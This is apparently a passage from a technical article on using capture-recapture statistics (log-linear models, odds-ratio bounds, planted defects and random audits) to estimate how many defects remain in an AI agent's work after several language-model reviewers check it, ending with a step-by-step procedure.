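In both cases the reviewers never influence each other, and they could find any of the defects. Any formula that uses only their lists must give the same estimate for both cases, so it must be wrong for at least one. Adding a third reviewer would probably distinguish the two, since it would find two or three new defects in the first case and about ten in the second. But if the work in either case had another 50 defects that none of the three reviewers could find, the third reviewer's results would be the same.

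Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, split the general problem into two parts. The first is how the found defects are distributed over the reviewers' lists, which can be estimated more precisely as the counts grow. The second is what share of all defects the reviewers found. The number found isn't enough to determine this share, because the total and the chance that every reviewer misses a defect are both unknown. For example, 72 found defects could be 96% of 75 or 60% of 120. An estimate therefore needs an assumption that links the two parts, and the data can't test that assumption. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise users who can't justify such an assumption to publish no estimate.

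Their example is an estimate of how many civilians were killed in the Kosovo war, based on four lists that together name 4,400 people. Separate organisations compiled two of the lists from interviews. One names 1,528 people, the other names 685, and 108 people appear on both. If these two lists are independent, the estimated total is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691. The standard assumption for four lists gives 16,941.

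### What a third reviewer can add

That standard assumption comes from log-linear models, the usual way to allow for dependence. These models describe the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. Three reviewers give seven counts: defects that all three found, that each pair found without the third, and that each reviewer found alone. The model has one baseline term, three terms for the reviewers' individual skills and three for the pairs' tendency to agree. Estimating these seven terms takes all seven counts, so the model can't estimate an eighth, the interaction among all three reviewers, and sets it to zero. Two reviewers give only three counts, so the model sets the term for their dependence on each other to zero.

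Write x123 for the number of defects that all three found, x12 for those that only reviewers 1 and 2 found, and x1 for those that only reviewer 1 found. The estimate is then

number missed by all three = x123 × x1 × x2 × x3 / (x12 × x13 × x23)

The assumption is that the odds ratio between any two reviewers is the same among the defects that the third found as among those it missed. The next table tries it on three cases:

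| Reviewers and defects | Found by all three | Found by one pair only | Found by one only | Implied misses | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar models, and tests that find half of everything | 24 | 24, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Three models; 80 defects found with probability 0.75, 20 never found | 33.8 | 11.3 each | 3.8 each | 1.3 | 21.3 |
| Three models; 45 defects always found, 75 found with probability 0.2 | 45.6 | 2.4 each | 9.6 each | 2,918 | 38.4 |

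The model works in the first row because only two of the sources depend on each other. In the second row, its estimate is as falsely reassuring as one that assumes independence. In the third, the obvious defects appear on all three lists, which creates the interaction that the model leaves out, so the estimate is about 76 times too high. A review of the literature on French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, advises using at least three sources to assess dependence. Three reviewers that use the same kind of language model meet that requirement, but the last two rows show that the estimate can still be badly wrong.

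Analysts often drop some of the pair terms to get a steadier estimate, but the result then depends heavily on which terms they drop. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses three samples of people who inject drugs in Brussels, 306 people in all. The estimated total ranged from 370 to 880, depending on which pairs the model allowed to be dependent. A standard model-selection criterion selected a model that gave 688. But in simulations based on these data, the 95% interval from the selected model contained the true number at most about 80% of the time.

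The detection profile method uses a different kind of formula but has the same limit, because it also extrapolates from the defects that someone found. It ranks defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve and extends it to estimate the total. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) switched between this method and capture-recapture according to the shape of the data, which prevented extreme errors on four NASA documents. With two reviewers, though, each defect found has a count of one or two, so the curve is fitted to at most two distinct values.

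### Supplying the correlation

If the user knows how strongly two reviewers' hits and misses are correlated, the total follows. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model*, proposed this for software inspections. For any assumed total, one can fill in the number that both reviewers missed and calculate the correlation. The correlation rises with the assumed total, so each value corresponds to exactly one total. For two lists of equal length n with m shared finds and correlation r, the solution is

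N = n² × (1 − r) / (m − r × n)

With r = 0 this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For two lists of 60 with 48 in common, a correlation of 0.5 gives a total of 3,600 × 0.5 / 18, or 100. The total is sensitive to the correlation. It is 84 at 0.3, 90 at 0.4, 120 at 0.6 and 180 at 0.7, and at 0.8 there is no finite total. Measured correlations between models cover most of this range.

Chun intended the correlation to come from past inspections, so the method assumes that the correlation between reviewers is the same for the current work as it was for earlier work. With three or more reviewers, each pair has its own target correlation, and usually no single total meets all of them, so the method picks the total that comes closest overall.

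For users without past data, Chun suggests a rule of thumb. The two lists limit the possible correlation, which in this example ranges from −0.2 if the reviewers missed nothing to 0.8 if they missed infinitely many defects. The rule takes the correlation 40% or 50% of the way up this range, here 0.2 or 0.3, which gives an estimated total of 80 or 84 defects. When the lists are equally long, this is equivalent to adding a third or a half of the number of singletons to the number of distinct defects found, and adding half gives the same estimate as the two-reviewer jackknife.

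In *Analysis of Software Quality via a Goal Programming Approach* (2006), a conference paper, Chun tried the rule on 24 made-up pairs of lists. Its estimates were off by 5% on average, compared with 44% for Lincoln-Petersen. But in every case the reviewers had found 80 of 100 defects. The rule's estimates were all between 87 and 104, and the same lists would have produced the same estimates if the true total had been 200. The rule does well when reviewers have found about four fifths of the defects, but the user doesn't know what fraction they have found and is using the rule to find out.

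### Stating a range for the dependence

Users who can't name one correlation may still be able to say how strong the dependence could plausibly be. The odds ratio is convenient for this. If both reviewers found *a* defects, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them found, then

number missed by both = Γ × *bc/a*

where Γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the odds ratio between the two reviewers. A value of 1 means independence. With 48 shared finds and 12 on each list alone, *bc/a* is 3:

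| Γ | Equivalent correlation | Missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 6 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 15 | 87 |
| 9.3 | 0.50 | 28 | 100 |

A Γ of 9.3 is less extreme than it sounds. For example, two reviewers who each find 60 of 100 defects have this Γ if the second finds 48 of the 60 that the first found (odds of 4 to 1) and 12 of the 40 that the first missed (odds of 3 to 7).

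Some of the experiments with known defects allow a direct calculation of Γ. For Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's test, it was 35 × 65 / (21 × 29), or 3.7. For Fox and colleagues' two ways of checking medical notes for missing facts, it was 8.3. In Stone's data, GPT-5.5 and Qwen both missed at least 21 defects, whereas their overlap implied 11, so Γ was at least 1.9. These values rightly include the effect of some defects being harder to find than others. Three cases are too few to settle what is typical, but a range of 2 to 8 is better supported than the value of 1 that Lincoln-Petersen assumes. Here, that range gives a total of 78 to 96.

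Even mild dependence can change the estimate substantially when the lists overlap little. In the Kosovo data, an odds ratio of 1.4 between the two lists of interviews raises the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942, and a ratio of about 2 raises it to 16,941, the log-linear model's estimate.

Sun and colleagues extend the idea to three or more lists and add the uncertainty due to chance. Each pair of lists, with its own limits on the odds ratio, gives a range for the total, and the true total must lie in all of the ranges. For Brussels they assumed that every pair was positively dependent:

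| Largest odds ratio allowed | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| 3 | 429–561 |
| 5 | 434–784 |
| 10 | 436–1,310 |

The amount of dependence one allows almost entirely determines the upper end of the range but hardly changes the lower end. When Sun and colleagues instead allowed a slight three-way interaction in the log-linear model, this method gave no upper limit.

A third list can also rule out values of Γ that are too small. The second Brussels sample included 103 people whom both other samples had missed, so the odds ratio between those two samples must be at least 1.5. The same check works with model reviewers. If a third model finds ten real defects that the first two missed, and *bc/a* for those two is 5, then Γ is at least 2.

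Theodoro tried such limits on the live test with agents' logs, using his own method rather than Sun and colleagues'. He compared the merged telemetry with the end state and let the odds ratio lie anywhere between 1 and Γ:

| Largest Γ allowed | Runs in which the interval held the true count | Average width, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 of 277 | 24 |
| 1.25 | 263 of 277 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 271 of 277 | 40 |
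| 2 | 271 of 277 | 57 |

Theodoro chose these values after seeing the results. They were large enough only because the end state was a different kind of source from the telemetry logs, so half of the runs needed a Γ between 0.83 and 1.29. With the two logs alone, an average run would have needed a Γ of about 28 or more, because 56 actions were missing from both logs, while the overlap between the logs implied that fewer than two were. This test therefore doesn't justify a limit of 1.5 for a user with two similar models.

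Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 didn't help in any of the last six runs. In four, the interval was already too high. In the other two, the telemetry included every action found in the end state, so the formula multiplied Γ by zero. The same happens with two reviewers whenever one's list contains everything on the other's. The estimate of missed defects is then zero for any value of Γ, even if the reviewers missed dozens.

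### Planting known defects

One way to learn Γ is to add defects to a copy of the work and see which of them the reviewers find. The user knows how many defects were planted, so they can count the ones that both reviewers missed. This is Mills's method from 1972. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for it.

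Suppose the user plants 50 defects. Both reviewers find 24 of them, each finds another 6 alone, and both miss 14. Γ is then 24 × 14 / (6 × 6), or 9.3. Among the real defects, both reviewers find 48 and each finds another 12 alone. The estimate assuming independence is 12 × 12 / 48, or 3 missed defects. Multiplying it by Γ gives 28 missed defects, for a total of 100.

A simpler calculation ignores the overlap. The two reviewers together found 36 of the 50 planted defects, or 72%. If they also found 72% of the real defects, the 72 real ones they found imply a total of 72 / 0.72, which is again 100. Chance variation in which planted defects the reviewers find gives this estimate a 95% range of about 87 to 123, compared with about 80 to 176 using Γ. The simpler calculation is more precise because Γ depends on two counts of only 6. Someone who has planted defects may therefore not need capture-recapture.

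The planted set should include omissions, which the user can create by deleting something the agent delivered, such as a required test or a paragraph that answers one of the questions. Suppose the reviewers find 27 of 30 planted wrong statements and 9 of 20 planted omissions. Recall is 90% for the first kind and 45% for the second. If the 72 real findings consist of 63 wrong statements and 9 omissions, the estimated total is 63 / 0.9 + 9 / 0.45, or 90. The pooled estimate of 100 was too high because omissions made up a larger share of the planted defects than of the real ones. If the user had planted only wrong statements, the estimate would have been 72 / 0.9, or 80, which leaves out most of the omissions the reviewers missed.

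All of this depends on whether planted defects resemble real ones, which no published study seems to have measured for agents' work. Planted defects tend to be easier to find, perhaps especially when a model writes them. Walia and Carver considered it essential to test capture-recapture on naturally occurring defects before using it in real projects, and the same caution applies here.

Γ measured on planted defects is probably too low if the defects were all made from one recipe. Some of the dependence between reviewers comes from differences in difficulty, and such defects are probably more alike than real ones. Planted defects that are only somewhat too easy could still show the right degree of dependence, even though they would overstate recall.

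The best defects to plant are mistakes that an agent made on similar tasks and that people caught later, like the defects in the NASA documents, which were found in later stages of development. These still leave out mistakes that nobody caught. If a defect is planted by deleting part of the work, the rest may still refer to the missing part, whereas an agent that overlooked a requirement would have left no such trace. Planting only a few defects in each copy also helps, because reviewers tend to report a smaller share when there are many. At five per copy, 50 planted defects require ten copies or ten different tasks. The user then has to make sure that nobody ships a copy with planted defects.

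### Auditing a random sample

People can avoid the question of realism by checking part of the agent's work in full. Epidemiologists use the same approach to count cases of a disease. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing list of cases, which need not be representative, with a random sample of the population. In its example, hospitals had reported recurrences of breast cancer among patients in Atlanta, and trained staff then reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. The random selection did not depend on whether a hospital had reported a recurrence, so the two sources are independent by design.

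For reviewers, the calculation is

total = defects the reviewers found + defects only the audit found / share of the work audited

Suppose the models found 72 defects in work with 50 sections. People then audit ten randomly chosen sections, a fifth of the work, and find 6 defects that no model reported. The estimated total is 72 + 6 / 0.2, or 102. This estimate works even if the models tend to miss the same defects, because the audit samples what all of them missed.

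The standard error is √(6 × 0.8) / 0.2, or about 11, which gives a wide 95% range of roughly 80 to 124. The audit alone would be less precise. If the ten sections contain 20 defects in all, scaling up gives a total of 100 with a standard error of 20. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) also finds that combining the sources this way is often much more precise than using the sample alone. Auditing 20 sections instead of ten would lower the combined estimate's standard error to about 7. These figures assume that each defect entered the sample separately, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few sections contain most of the missed defects.

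The sample that people audit has to be random. Scaling up from the parts that look suspicious or where the models disagreed would exaggerate the total. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after the first source has finished, so that the sample can't influence who ends up on the first list. For the same reason, the reviewers shouldn't be told which sections people will check.

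Sampling by section works poorly for omissions, because a part the agent never wrote isn't in any section. It is better to split the user's request into separate requirements, draw a random sample of them, and check whether the work meets each one.

Doerfler and colleagues assume that auditors make no mistakes, but human reviewers do. In the NASA experiments, whole teams of professionals missed 31% of the defects. If the auditors notice only 3 of the 6 defects in the example, the estimated total falls to 87. A partial check is to hide the models' findings from the auditors and count how many of the known defects in the sampled sections the auditors find. If they find 7 of 14, they probably miss at least half of the other defects too, so the 3 they noticed should count as at least 6.

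### A procedure for two or three reviewers

1. Give each reviewer the original request and the complete work in a fresh session, and ask for every defect. Use the same general prompt for all of them, and don't show any reviewer another's findings.
2. Check each finding against the work, without knowing how many reviewers reported it, and remove the false ones.
3. Match the remaining findings by asking whether one repair would resolve both. Count the shared finds (*a*) and those on one list only (*b* and *c*).
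4. If any of the three counts is zero, report the defects found and give no estimate from the overlap.
5. Otherwise multiply *bc/a* by a low and a high value of Γ. Take these from planted defects or audits of similar work, with the same models and prompts. Without such data, 2 and 8 are a rough starting point.
6. With three reviewers, do this for each pair. Raise Γ for any pair if the third reviewer found more new defects than the formula allows, and keep the totals that fit all three ranges.
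7. Report the number of confirmed defects, the range and the assumed Γ together.
8. If a missed defect would be costly, have people audit a random sample of the requirements, whatever the range turns out to be.

For the accounting program, whose lists of ten and eight findings had five in common, *bc/a* is 3. The report would give 13 defects found and another 6 to 24 remaining if Γ is between 2 and 8. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the number of shared findings. With one more shared finding, it would be 3 to 11, and with one fewer, 12 to 48. A user who reviews many small changes by the same agent can learn more by planting defects or auditing across all of them than by refining the estimate for any one change.

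If two general reviewers have few confirmed findings in common, the work probably contains many more defects, and positive dependence between the reviewers would mean that there are even more. The user should first check for overlooked matches and for reviewers that were looking for different things. If neither explains the low overlap, it makes sense to get another review or return the work to the agent, without needing an exact estimate.

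High overlap between reviewers is only weak evidence that few defects remain. If two reviewers share 57 findings and each has 3 of its own, the estimated number of missed defects is 0.2 at Γ = 1 and about 1 at Γ = 8. But the two lists would be the same if the work had dozens more defects that neither model can find.
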